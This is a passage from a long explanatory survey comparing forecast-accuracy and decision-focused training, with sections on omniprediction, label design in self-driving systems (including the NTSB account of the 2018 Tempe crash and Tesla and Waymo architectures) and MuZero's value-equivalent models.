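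The accuracy of the forecasts fits this account only loosely. At degree 2, the average squared error was 0.00 after rounding for squared-error training, 0.01 for PEAR, 0.31 for SPO+ and 1.16 for LAVA. Their regrets with the new corners follow the same order. But PFYL, which learns from randomly perturbed costs, had a larger error than any of these, at 1.78, and the same regret as SPO+. Lee and colleagues suggest that existing decision-focused methods memorise good paths instead of learning costs that transfer.

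None of the forecasters was retrained. A company could run SPO+ again for the new corners with its old data, because the records contain the cost of every road. It could not do this if it had stored only the best route for each morning.

### Removing the part of an error that changes nothing

PEAR, short for Projected Error As Regret-gradient, starts from the ordinary forecast error and removes the part that cannot affect the decision. Suppose an investor divides a fund among three equally risky, unrelated shares, and the forecast returns are too high by 3, 3 and 6 percentage points. The holdings must add up to the whole fund, so the same error in all three forecasts doesn't change how the investor divides the fund. PEAR subtracts the average error of 4 and trains on the remaining errors of −1, −1 and 2.

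More generally, PEAR trains on

P(ĉ − c)

where P does two things. It rescales the errors according to how sharply the objective curves, and it keeps only the directions in which the decision can move without breaking a constraint that currently binds. Lee and colleagues prove that the result is the exact gradient of the regret, meaning its rate of change with respect to the forecasts, as long as the objective is curved and the same constraints keep binding.

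The cost of a route is linear, so they add a small quadratic term that lets the solution spread over several routes during training. They also put back some of the discarded error, scaled to a tenth of the size of the part they kept.

PEAR may have done better with the new corners than the other decision-focused methods partly because it puts some of the error back, since the discarded part includes errors that cancel at a junction. Lee and colleagues varied how much they put back, but only on problems that hadn't changed, so their experiments don't show whether this is the reason. At degree 8, PEAR still had a higher regret with the new corners (21.4%) than squared-error training (14.0%).

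### A new budget and short sales

Squared-error training was not the most robust method in every test. In the knapsack problem, the optimiser picks from 100 items with known weights and forecast values, without exceeding a weight limit. Lee and colleagues trained the forecasters with the limit set at half the items' total weight, then changed it. These are the regrets at degree 8.

| Weight limit | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
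|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.25% | 1.98% | 1.63% |
| 50% (as in training) | 2.29% | 0.76% | 0.44% |
| 70% | 2.04% | 1.19% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 2.73% | 3.07% | 1.23% |

SPO+ still beat squared error when the knapsack limit fell to 30%, but not when it rose to 90%. Both results also held at degrees 2, 4 and 6. With a 90% limit, nearly everything fits, and the decision is which few items to leave out. SPO+ probably learned little about how those items compare, because most of them were never close to being chosen during training. Its training also hit the ten-minute cap in every knapsack setting, so longer training might have changed its figures.

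Forecast accuracy is a poor guide to regret here. At degree 8, PEAR had the lowest regret at every weight limit, but its average squared error was 188, compared with 141 for SPO+ and 139 for squared-error training. Lee and colleagues think that choosing items for a knapsack depends more on ranking them correctly than on predicting their exact values. At degrees 2 and 4, however, SPO+ had slightly less regret than PEAR with a 30% weight limit.

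The third test used share prices of large US companies from 2010 to 2024. The forecaster predicted returns over the next 21 trading days, and the optimiser balanced expected return against risk. The optimiser could only buy shares during training, but in the test it could also sell them short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall.

| Training method | Buying only | Short sales up to 10% of the fund per share | Short sales up to 100% per share |
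|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.8% | 119.9% | 138.3% |
| PEAR | 85.4% | 124.1% | 153.4% |
| QPTH | 87.9% | 129.3% | 162.4% |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4% | 129.8% | 167.6% |

QPTH and CvxpyLayers are earlier methods that compute how the optimiser's solution responds to each forecast. All three decision-focused methods did better than squared error before the change and worse after it. Their advantage before the change is weak evidence, since their regrets varied by about 7 points between runs. None of the forecasters was good, since a regret of around 90% means the portfolio missed most of the risk-adjusted gain available with hindsight.

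As with the forest road, it makes no difference whether the forecast for a share is slightly bad or terrible if the optimiser would never buy it, but it does matter once short sales are possible. In all three tests, the decision-focused methods did worst when the new problem depended on quantities that had not mattered in the old one.

### When forecasting first wins

If the problem stays the same, the better method depends on the model and the amount of data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of fitting a model of uncertain quantities. One is to fit the model by standard statistical methods and then use it to optimise decisions. The other is to choose the version of the model whose decisions would have done best on past data.

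Training for accurate forecasts provably beats training for good decisions if some version of the model matches the truth and there is enough data. For any given amount of regret, training for accurate forecasts is at least as likely to stay below that amount. If no version of the model matches the truth, the order reverses.

Suppose a baker loses 1 on every unsold loaf and 9 on every missed sale. By the same reasoning as for the treatment threshold, the baker should bake enough loaves to meet demand on 9/(1 + 9), or 90%, of days. If demand follows a bell curve, the baker can estimate its average and spread from all past days and use them to calculate the 90% point. The baker could also find the number of loaves that would have minimized past losses, which is roughly the 90% point of recorded demand.

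The second estimate is less precise because it depends mainly on the few days near that point. Over many days, its variance and the baker's average regret are both about 1.6 times what they are with the first estimate. But if coach parties sometimes arrive and demand doesn't follow a bell curve, the first method may settle on the wrong number however long the baker keeps records, while the second still approaches the right one.

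Elmachtoub and colleagues give a similar explanation for the general case. Near the best decision, regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the model's estimated settings. When the model is right and the sample is large, no standard alternative estimates those settings more precisely than maximum likelihood, which picks the settings that make the recorded data most probable. The proof covers smooth problems, with or without constraints. Choosing a route isn't a smooth problem, but the researchers cite earlier work with a similar result for linear problems. The road grid results also fit this explanation, since SPO+ had no clear advantage at degree 2, where the linear model was nearly right, and a large one at degree 8.

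A forecaster can also predict the wrong summary of an uncertain quantity. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) studies the gap between the two approaches, assuming that each has the best possible prediction for its own training loss. Since there is then no estimation error, any gap must come from the choice of target. For example, a perfect forecast of the baker's average demand doesn't give the 90% point. Averages are all a planner needs for travel times, however, because, as Liu explains, the expected time of a route is the sum of the expected times of its roads.

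### One forecast for a loss chosen later

For a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability describes all the uncertainty, so one forecast could in principle serve every decision that depends on the outcome. An omnipredictor, an idea from 2022, is a forecaster guaranteed to work for every loss function in a large family. A loss function assigns a number to each combination of an action and an outcome. Users can choose a loss function from the family after training, without retraining the forecaster.

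Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give the definition. A forecaster p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the family,

average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(h(x), y) for any h in H, plus ε

Here x is a case, p(x) is its forecast probability and y is its outcome, 0 or 1. H is a class of competing rules, and ε is a small tolerance. The function k adapts the forecast to the loss. Given a probability v, it returns the action a that minimises

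v × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − v) × ℓ(a, 0)

The action k(v) has the lowest expected loss if v is the true probability, and finding it takes no data. If the actions are to treat or leave alone, k is a threshold rule. If the loss is the squared error of a forecast, k returns the probability unchanged, and if it is the absolute error, k returns the more likely outcome.

The guarantee is only relative to H. Suppose H contains every scoring chart that uses up to five of a patient's measurements. Then for any costs in the family, the adapted forecast loses at most ε more per patient, on average, than the best of these charts for those costs. The underlying forecast stays the same even when a change in costs changes which chart is best. If all the charts are poor, the forecast may be poor as well.

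Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, explain why the guarantee needs to limit the class of competing rules. Serving every possible user almost as well as any rule could is about as hard as learning each person's true probability. If there are ten measurements per person and the probability can be any reasonably smooth function of them, halving the average error can take about 4,000 times as much data. When the competing rules have limited complexity, halving the allowed gap from the best of them takes about four times as much.

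A simulated population helps explain why an omnipredictor can exist. Each person's outcome in it is a random draw with exactly the forecast probability. No rule can beat the adapted forecast there, because k picks the best action for that probability. If the adapted forecast and every competitor each have an average loss in the real population within ε of their average loss in the simulated one, then a competitor can beat the adapted forecast by at most 2ε in the real population. The forecast therefore doesn't have to be right about every person, as long as these average losses are nearly the same in both populations.

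Early methods needed a lot of data. One from 2023 required a number of examples proportional to 1/ε^10, so halving ε took about 1,000 times as many. Okoroafor and colleagues bring this close to 1/ε², which is what training for a single loss requires. They do this by combining a check against the competitors with a weaker condition than calibration. Calibration requires forecasts to be right on average at each probability, so that 20% of the cases with a forecast of 20% turn out to be positive. The weaker condition requires the errors to average out only over all the cases on one side of each possible threshold.

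*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits that perfect calibration alone gives users who see only the forecast. Users who act on the forecast suffer the average loss they expected, and they could not have done better by treating the forecast as some other number. But a clinic that gave every patient the population's average risk would also be perfectly calibrated, and its forecasts would be useless for deciding whom to treat. The comparison with H rules out such a forecast if H contains a rule that separates patients well.

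The second benefit is hard to verify. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate how much users could gain by adjusting the forecasts if any adjustment is allowed, or even if the adjustments must be smooth. The estimate becomes feasible if the adjustments must keep the forecasts in the same order. They also show that isotonic regression, a common order-preserving correction method, does nearly as well as the best such adjustment for every loss in a broad family at once.

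### Subgroups and other limits

An average over all patients can hide bad results for some of them. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee so that users can choose a group of patients as well as a loss. In the paper's example, an intensive care doctor and an insurance actuary use the same predicted probabilities but care about different mistakes and patients. The adaptation step is the same as before, and neither user needs access to the training data.

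The tolerance is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is looser for small groups. For a group that makes up 4% of patients, it is five times as large as for the whole population. The number of examples needed grows with 1/ε³, or with 1/ε² if the forecasts may be partly random. Adding more groups requires few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

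The users' freedom has limits, because someone has to specify the possible losses, groups and competing rules before training. The family of losses can be infinite and include all the standard ones, so the choice of groups and competing rules is likely to matter more. The guarantee also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the training data, and it covers only losses that depend on the outcome the model forecasts. A hospital with a forecast of death within 12 hours would need a new forecast to plan for readmissions within 30 days.

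A stricter limit applies when forecasts are made one at a time and the cases may arrive in the least favourable order. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* that no forecaster in this setting can succeed for all bounded proper losses, even against only two simple competitors. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability is always an optimal strategy. After T forecasts, there is always some bounded proper loss for which the forecaster's expected total is at least T/12 worse than the better competitor's, so the average gap is at least 1/12 however large T is.

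The difficulty comes from losses that jump at a threshold, as when a user acts only above some probability. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the outcomes can find one that suits a competitor perfectly. The problem goes away if the list of losses is finite and fixed in advance, for example one for each whole-percentage threshold. It also goes away for "mixable" losses, which include squared error. For these, Liu and colleagues give a method whose total gap grows roughly with the cube root of T, the number of forecasts. With 1,000 times as many forecasts, the total gap grows about tenfold and the average gap falls to about a hundredth.

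All these guarantees concern a single yes-or-no outcome. Gibbs and Tibshirani say their methods extend to other one-dimensional targets, such as an average or a quantile like the baker's 90% point, but forecasting several quantities at once is much harder and is still an open problem. A route planner needs a forecast for every road (40 in the small test grid), so these results don't yet provide one set of travel times that is good enough for every start and destination.

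## Object names, free space and copied steering in driving systems

A self-driving car has to decide, many times a second, how to steer and when to brake. Suppose its camera shows a van stopped ahead. Engineers could train a network to output "van" with an outline of the vehicle, "22 metres to the next obstacle in this lane", or "brake". The first two are property labels, and the third is an action label copied from what a human driver did. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, call these designs mediated perception, direct perception and behaviour reflex, respectively, and argue for direct perception.

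### Thirteen numbers and a controller

To train their network, Chen and colleagues drove for 12 hours in a racing game, which supplied 484,815 screenshots with the true distances. The network outputs 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written program, the controller, then steers by the formula

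steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width)

where C depends on driving conditions. To overtake, the controller aims for the centre of another lane. The network's task stays the same, so the choice between following and overtaking remains in code that an engineer can read and change.

Chen and colleagues object that copied steering gives similar pictures conflicting labels. Behind a slow car, one driver brakes, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right. A network trained to minimise its average error could output a steering angle between left and right, which would send it straight into the slow car. A steering angle also gives the network little information about which parts of a picture matter.

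A copying network trained as a comparison followed an empty track easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the car in front, while the 13-number system drove without collisions. The test was uneven because the copying network was trained on about 80,000 pictures of driving in traffic, a sixth as many as the other network had.

Free space, meaning the area a car could move into, is a similar kind of output to the 13 numbers, though it isn't one of them. It is useful because the network doesn't need a name for every possible obstacle. However, a map of free space doesn't show where a pedestrian will step next or that an empty oncoming lane is off limits.

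The table sets out what each design needs, assuming that engineers write the planner or controller by hand.

| | Object names | Distances and free space | Copied steering and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Name and outline of each object | Measurements from a simulator or laser scanner | Recordings of a driver's controls |
| What engineers can check | Missed and misnamed objects | Errors in metres | Differences from the driver, and how whole trips go |
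| New traffic rule | Edit the planner; add a class if the rule needs one | Edit the controller; add a quantity if the rule needs one | Find recordings that obey the rule and retrain |
| Different vehicle | Adjust the planner; retrain if the cameras move | Adjust the controller; retrain if the cameras move | Convert the recorded controls or make new recordings, then retrain |
| New city | Label unfamiliar objects | Check that the quantities still make sense | Add recordings if streets or habits differ |

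Suppose a city bans right turns at red lights. If the planner already receives the colour of the light, an engineer can add the ban in a few lines of code. For a network trained to copy drivers' steering, every recorded right turn on red becomes a wrong label. The company could delete those turns, but it would first have to find them, and the easiest way would be to use a network that recognises red lights.

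A quantity that a network was trained to output can also be meaningless in a new place. When Chen and colleagues moved to KITTI, a collection of pictures from European streets, most of the pictures had no lane markings, so they had to train another network with new outputs, namely the positions of the nearest cars ahead, to the left and to the right. Its average error was 6.3 metres, the same as for a detector that drew boxes around cars and converted them into distances.

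### Depth and object maps in unfamiliar streets

Supporters of copying expect a network to learn whatever perception it needs from the driving task alone. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, tested this in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. All their agents learned to steer by copying the game's autopilot. Some received only the picture, while others also received maps of the distance, class, motion and surface colour of whatever was at each point in it.

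The agents trained on 100 short routes, and the researchers tested them on 40 routes in a different part of the game world. An agent succeeded if it reached its destination without damaging the car. Agents given all the maps succeeded about twice as often as agents given only the picture. Depth and object classes helped most, while motion and surface colour seemed less useful.

On routes from the training set, the agents had success rates of 97% to 100% in city driving. The maps therefore made little difference on familiar streets, and a test confined to those streets would not have shown their benefit.

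The game supplies perfect maps, which a real car would not have, so Zhou and colleagues trained a network to predict the maps from the picture. Agents using the predicted maps still did significantly better than agents given the picture alone. An agent with the same network structure but no map labels needed about ten times as much driving data to match the one that predicted its maps, so the advantage came from the extra labels rather than a bigger network.

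This is good evidence that property labels help a copying agent generalise when data are scarce. But the standard training set held only 3.5 hours of driving, and the experiment doesn't show how much the maps would help with thousands of times as much data.

### Fourteen classes or six

More classes don't necessarily improve driving. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, to copy about 10 hours of an autopilot's driving. Each agent received its speed, a command such as "turn left" and, in place of the camera image, a map in which every point had a class. The agents trained in one simulated town and were tested in another, in new weather.

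The full map had 14 classes. Behl and colleagues first kept the seven they expected to matter most: road, pavement, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light. With perfect maps, the seven-class agent did better than the 14-class agent at every level of traffic. Also dropping "pavement" made little difference in empty streets and regular traffic. But when they relabelled lane markings as road too, the overall success rate fell from 67% to 29%.

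A lane marking is paint on a drivable surface, so someone sorting materials or obstacles might well merge it with the road, but it matters to a driver because it shows where to drive. Fences, walls and vegetation look different, but a car has to stay off all of them. The result supports choosing categories by how they affect what the car should do, even when the labels only name what is there.

Simpler labels also save a lot of work. Labelling 6,400 pictures in fine detail with 14 classes would take about 7,500 hours, and agents that used a map-making network trained on those labels succeeded in 50% of trips. Labelling 1,600 pictures with six classes, with only boxes drawn around vehicles, pedestrians and lights, would take about 50 hours, and agents that used the resulting network succeeded in 58%. A similar agent that learned to copy driving directly from camera pictures averaged 26% over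 five training runs, and its best run succeeded twice as often as its worst.

The six classes suit this test, in which an agent failed only if it crashed or ran out of time. The classes that Behl and colleagues dropped included "traffic sign", and ignoring a sign didn't count as a failure. A company whose cars must obey stop signs would have to put that class back and label the pictures again.

Behl and colleagues also tested an earlier system that reduced the scene to estimates of six hand-chosen driving quantities and passed them to a hand-written controller. In regular traffic and familiar weather, it completed 26% of trips, compared with 82% for the agent with six classes and boxes. They warn that a poor choice of quantities can't be corrected later, but the controller may also have contributed to the low completion rate.

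### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along it. An "other" object got no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

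| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
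| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Most times the software changed the woman's class, it treated her as a new, motionless object. When a class lasted a little longer, the software could use some of her earlier positions, but it also applied the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, when she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

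The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the right class alone might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. Away from crosswalks, it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Crossing there was illegal, but the law was a poor basis for predicting what people would do. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

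The categories therefore contributed in two ways. The software made an assumption about movement for each category, and none of these assumptions fitted a person wheeling a bicycle across a road. It also discarded her earlier positions, which was a separate design choice, since it could have kept them under the same four classes. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions and to allow for crossings outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But it also classified her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much either change would have achieved alone.

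Other failures were unrelated to categories. When the software detected the emergency, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it was designed to slow down only gradually if the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

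Uber relied on a human operator to handle emergencies, and a few months before the crash it had switched from two operators per car to one. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

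A map of free space might not have prevented the crash. The software planned a path around an object it couldn't name once that object was partly in the car's lane. It needed to predict her movement earlier, and a map of the space that is currently free doesn't do that. The crash is better evidence against predicting an object's movement from its name than against naming objects at all.

### Tesla's case for a single network

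In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a different way to avoid such assumptions. He says Tesla replaced its separate modules with an end-to-end system, a single network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next action.

His main argument is that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. In one of his examples, a large puddle blocks the lane and the car can avoid it only by entering the oncoming lane, which is usually a bad idea, but the road ahead is visibly empty. To write a planner by hand, engineers would have to set penalties for the puddle and the oncoming lane in every such situation. Recordings of good drivers contain the trade-off without anyone having to state it.

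In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) applies the same argument to intentions. A Tesla waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, but backed up and went around some geese that were sitting still. He thinks it is practically impossible to list what birds might want and code a response to each. Uber's list of goals was a small attempt of this kind, and it included none for the woman in Tempe.

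Elluswamy also argues that separate modules lose information, because the planner receives only what the designers chose to pass on. In a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he adds that end-to-end training sends corrections from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Like training on regret, this penalizes a perception mistake according to its effect on the decision.

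Elluswamy estimates that the network has to reduce about two billion pieces of input to two outputs, steering and acceleration. It is difficult to do this without learning false connections, such as braking because tree branches are moving. Tesla relies on rare situations collected from its fleet to prevent this.

He reports that the first version Tesla shipped to China had no Chinese training data, and shows it handling narrow mountain roads. If so, developers don't always have to collect new examples of human driving for the system to copy in a new country. But the evidence is a selection of videos, which can't show how often the software failed there or broke a local rule.

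### Waymo's case for keeping objects

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses end-to-end training. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned features, with corrections passing through all of them during training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's plans, run simulations and grade its driving.

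In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo accepts part of Tesla's argument. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and says data should determine what is relevant. But it rejects a pure end-to-end system because engineers can't easily tell how one reaches a decision. A separate AI-based layer in the car therefore checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block any path that breaks them. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would also favour a company with its head start.

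Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* is right that the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights and a map of occupied space. Elluswamy says engineers can use these outputs to trace a wrong action to something the network misunderstood, and that predicting them can help the network choose the right action. But he says only the control actions matter in the car. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a separate check should be able to overrule the driving network.

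Tesla's extra outputs are useful for finding faults, but a correct output doesn't prove that the network used the information when it chose the action. Two of the medical models that missed every collapsed lung had kept some of the relevant information without using it in their answers. Waymo's check can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the model's list of objects if it relies on that list. If a traffic law changed, Waymo could update the check, but the driving model might keep proposing illegal turns until the company retrained it.

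Neither company backs its argument with a published comparison of the same car with and without structured outputs. Both publish crash statistics, but their cars also differ in sensors, maps, routes and human supervision, so those figures can't show which outputs are better. The older experiments can't show this either. An agent without map labels caught up when it had ten times the data, and Tesla can collect data from more than a million cars running its software.

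Copying human drivers is now only part of the training. Elluswamy warns that a network can match recorded driving very well and still drive badly. One possible reason, which Behl and colleagues mention, is that a network trained to copy drivers meets situations on the road that differ from those in its training recordings. Tesla has built a simulator that generates video in response to the network's actions and can be used for reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and its cars' driverless trips now far outnumber its recordings of human driving.

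## MuZero's model of its games, trained on rewards, values and moves

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, looks ahead with a learned model of its games. Unlike Tesla's simulator, this model doesn't generate video, and its training never compares its output with the next screen or board. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained the model to predict only rewards, values and the moves its own search selects. All three targets depend on what the game rewards, so MuZero is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of a model trained on action labels.

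A state is the complete situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away adds 8.1. Value also depends on the agent's policy, because a player who blunders can lose from a winning position.

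### Searching without a board

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a probability for each move. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

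MuZero plans by tree search, which explores a branching set of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average for every move on the way there. At each branch, MuZero tries the move with the highest total of

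average value so far + c × prior × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability that the network gave the move before any search, and c sets its weight. The second term favours moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each move.

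In Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had the rules from the start. It also beat the previous best program, which used no model, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### The three targets

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the recorded actions into its model for K steps (five in the original experiments) and compares the predictions with what happened:

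loss = sum over steps 0 to K of (reward error + value error + move error) + c‖θ‖²

The reward error compares the predicted reward with the one the game gave. The value error compares the predicted value with the final result in a board game (−1, 0 or 1). Atari games give rewards along the way, so there the target is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the next n rewards, γ is the discount and ν is the search's own estimate of the value n steps later. With n = 2, a discount of 0.9, rewards of 1 and 0, and a later estimate of 10, the target is 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1.

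The move error compares the network's probabilities with each move's share of visits in the search. If the search visited "left" 40 times and "right" 10 times, the targets are 80% and 20%. A computer works out this action label, although it uses a learned model of the game to do so. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, small and uses no data from the game.

Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that models which predict whole screens use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter for planning. MuZero avoids this by predicting only rewards, values and moves, but these depend on the game's goal. If an Atari game began to reward survival instead of points, every value and preferred move could be wrong, while the recorded screens would still be correct. MuZero stores its past games, so engineers could work out new targets from them and retrain, but the existing model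 would keep predicting points.

### When two models count as equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise meaning to the idea that a model needs only what planning uses. Take a policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values, is

update(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

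where a is the action that the policy picks in state s, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every combination of the two.

Suppose a door leads to a kitchen 70% of the time and a garden otherwise. If the only function in the set gives both places a value of 5, a model can assign any probability to the kitchen and still produce the right update. Adding a function that gives the kitchen a value of 1 and the garden 0 rules out every probability except 70%.

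Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. A game with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free numbers in its transition probabilities. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, four sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different functions leave at most 200 of these undetermined, and with ten such functions instead of five, none are left. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when the available models are too simple to represent all the observed transitions, the one that fits them best may give wrong updates even though another model of the same kind would give correct ones.

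*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the principle, which only requires a model to give the true value of each policy. Many imperfect models can meet this requirement for every policy, and planning with any of them finds a best policy for the real game. Scenery that doesn't affect the reward can behave in any way in such a model. But if only one policy is best, leaving it out of the requirement can break the guarantee. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the model's errors in policies' values. These values all depend on one reward function, so the guarantee doesn't extend to another.

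### States that a planner can merge

A model that ignores part of the world treats some different states as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five rules for merging states. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical form of a game with states, actions and rewards. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, lists the rules' guarantees.

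| What merged states must have in common | Does planning always find a best policy? |
|---|---|
| The reward and the next merged state for each action | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under best play | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

The last rule can fail even though it preserves every correct move. "Go right" may be best both in a room beside the exit and in one far from it. Merging the rooms gives them a single value, so the planner may misjudge which one is worth reaching.

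All five rules assume a fixed reward. In an invented example, a robot starts at junction A or B, makes one move and stops.

| | Left leads to | Right leads to | Best move for parcels | Best move for charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction A | A parcel | A charger | Left | Right |
| Junction B | A parcel and a charger | An empty room | Left | Left |

If the robot earns 1 for reaching a parcel, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0 at both junctions, so every rule in the list allows the junctions to be merged. Even the strictest does, because a charger and an empty room are both worth 0. When the battery runs low and the reward switches to reaching a charger, the robot should go right at A and left at B. A planner that merges the junctions will go the wrong way at one of them.

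MuZero's loss would not penalise merging A and B, because their rewards, values and best moves are the same. The network might still distinguish them, as an image classifier can with two eye diseases that lead to the same referral. A model trained to predict the next camera picture would have to distinguish them if the charger is visible.

Walsh and colleagues propose a cautious way to reuse a set of merged states. The agent first solves several tasks, then keeps every feature that mattered in at least one of them. If charging had been one of those tasks, the robot would still have the information it needs. The method assumes the agent has seen many tasks and that new ones come from the same source.

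### MuZero's predictions away from its own play

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), researchers tested whether MuZero's model gives correct values in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For any starting state and sequence of h actions, they measured

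error = |true discounted reward over h steps − reward predicted by the model|

They first tested each model on its agent's own policy, which had produced the model's training data. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost perfect, but the error grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same as in training. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy they were trained on.

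He and colleagues then went through every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices had become less varied.

Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible player would try, so He and colleagues also tested the models on better policies, using saved copies of each agent. They took the model from one point in training and used it to predict the value of the same agent's policy at other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the stronger policies that came later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five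 steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

This limits how much an agent can improve by searching longer. If its model gives the wrong value to a better way of playing, a longer search won't reliably find that way of playing. To measure this, the researchers removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model. When they also replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all moves, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, planning failed completely.

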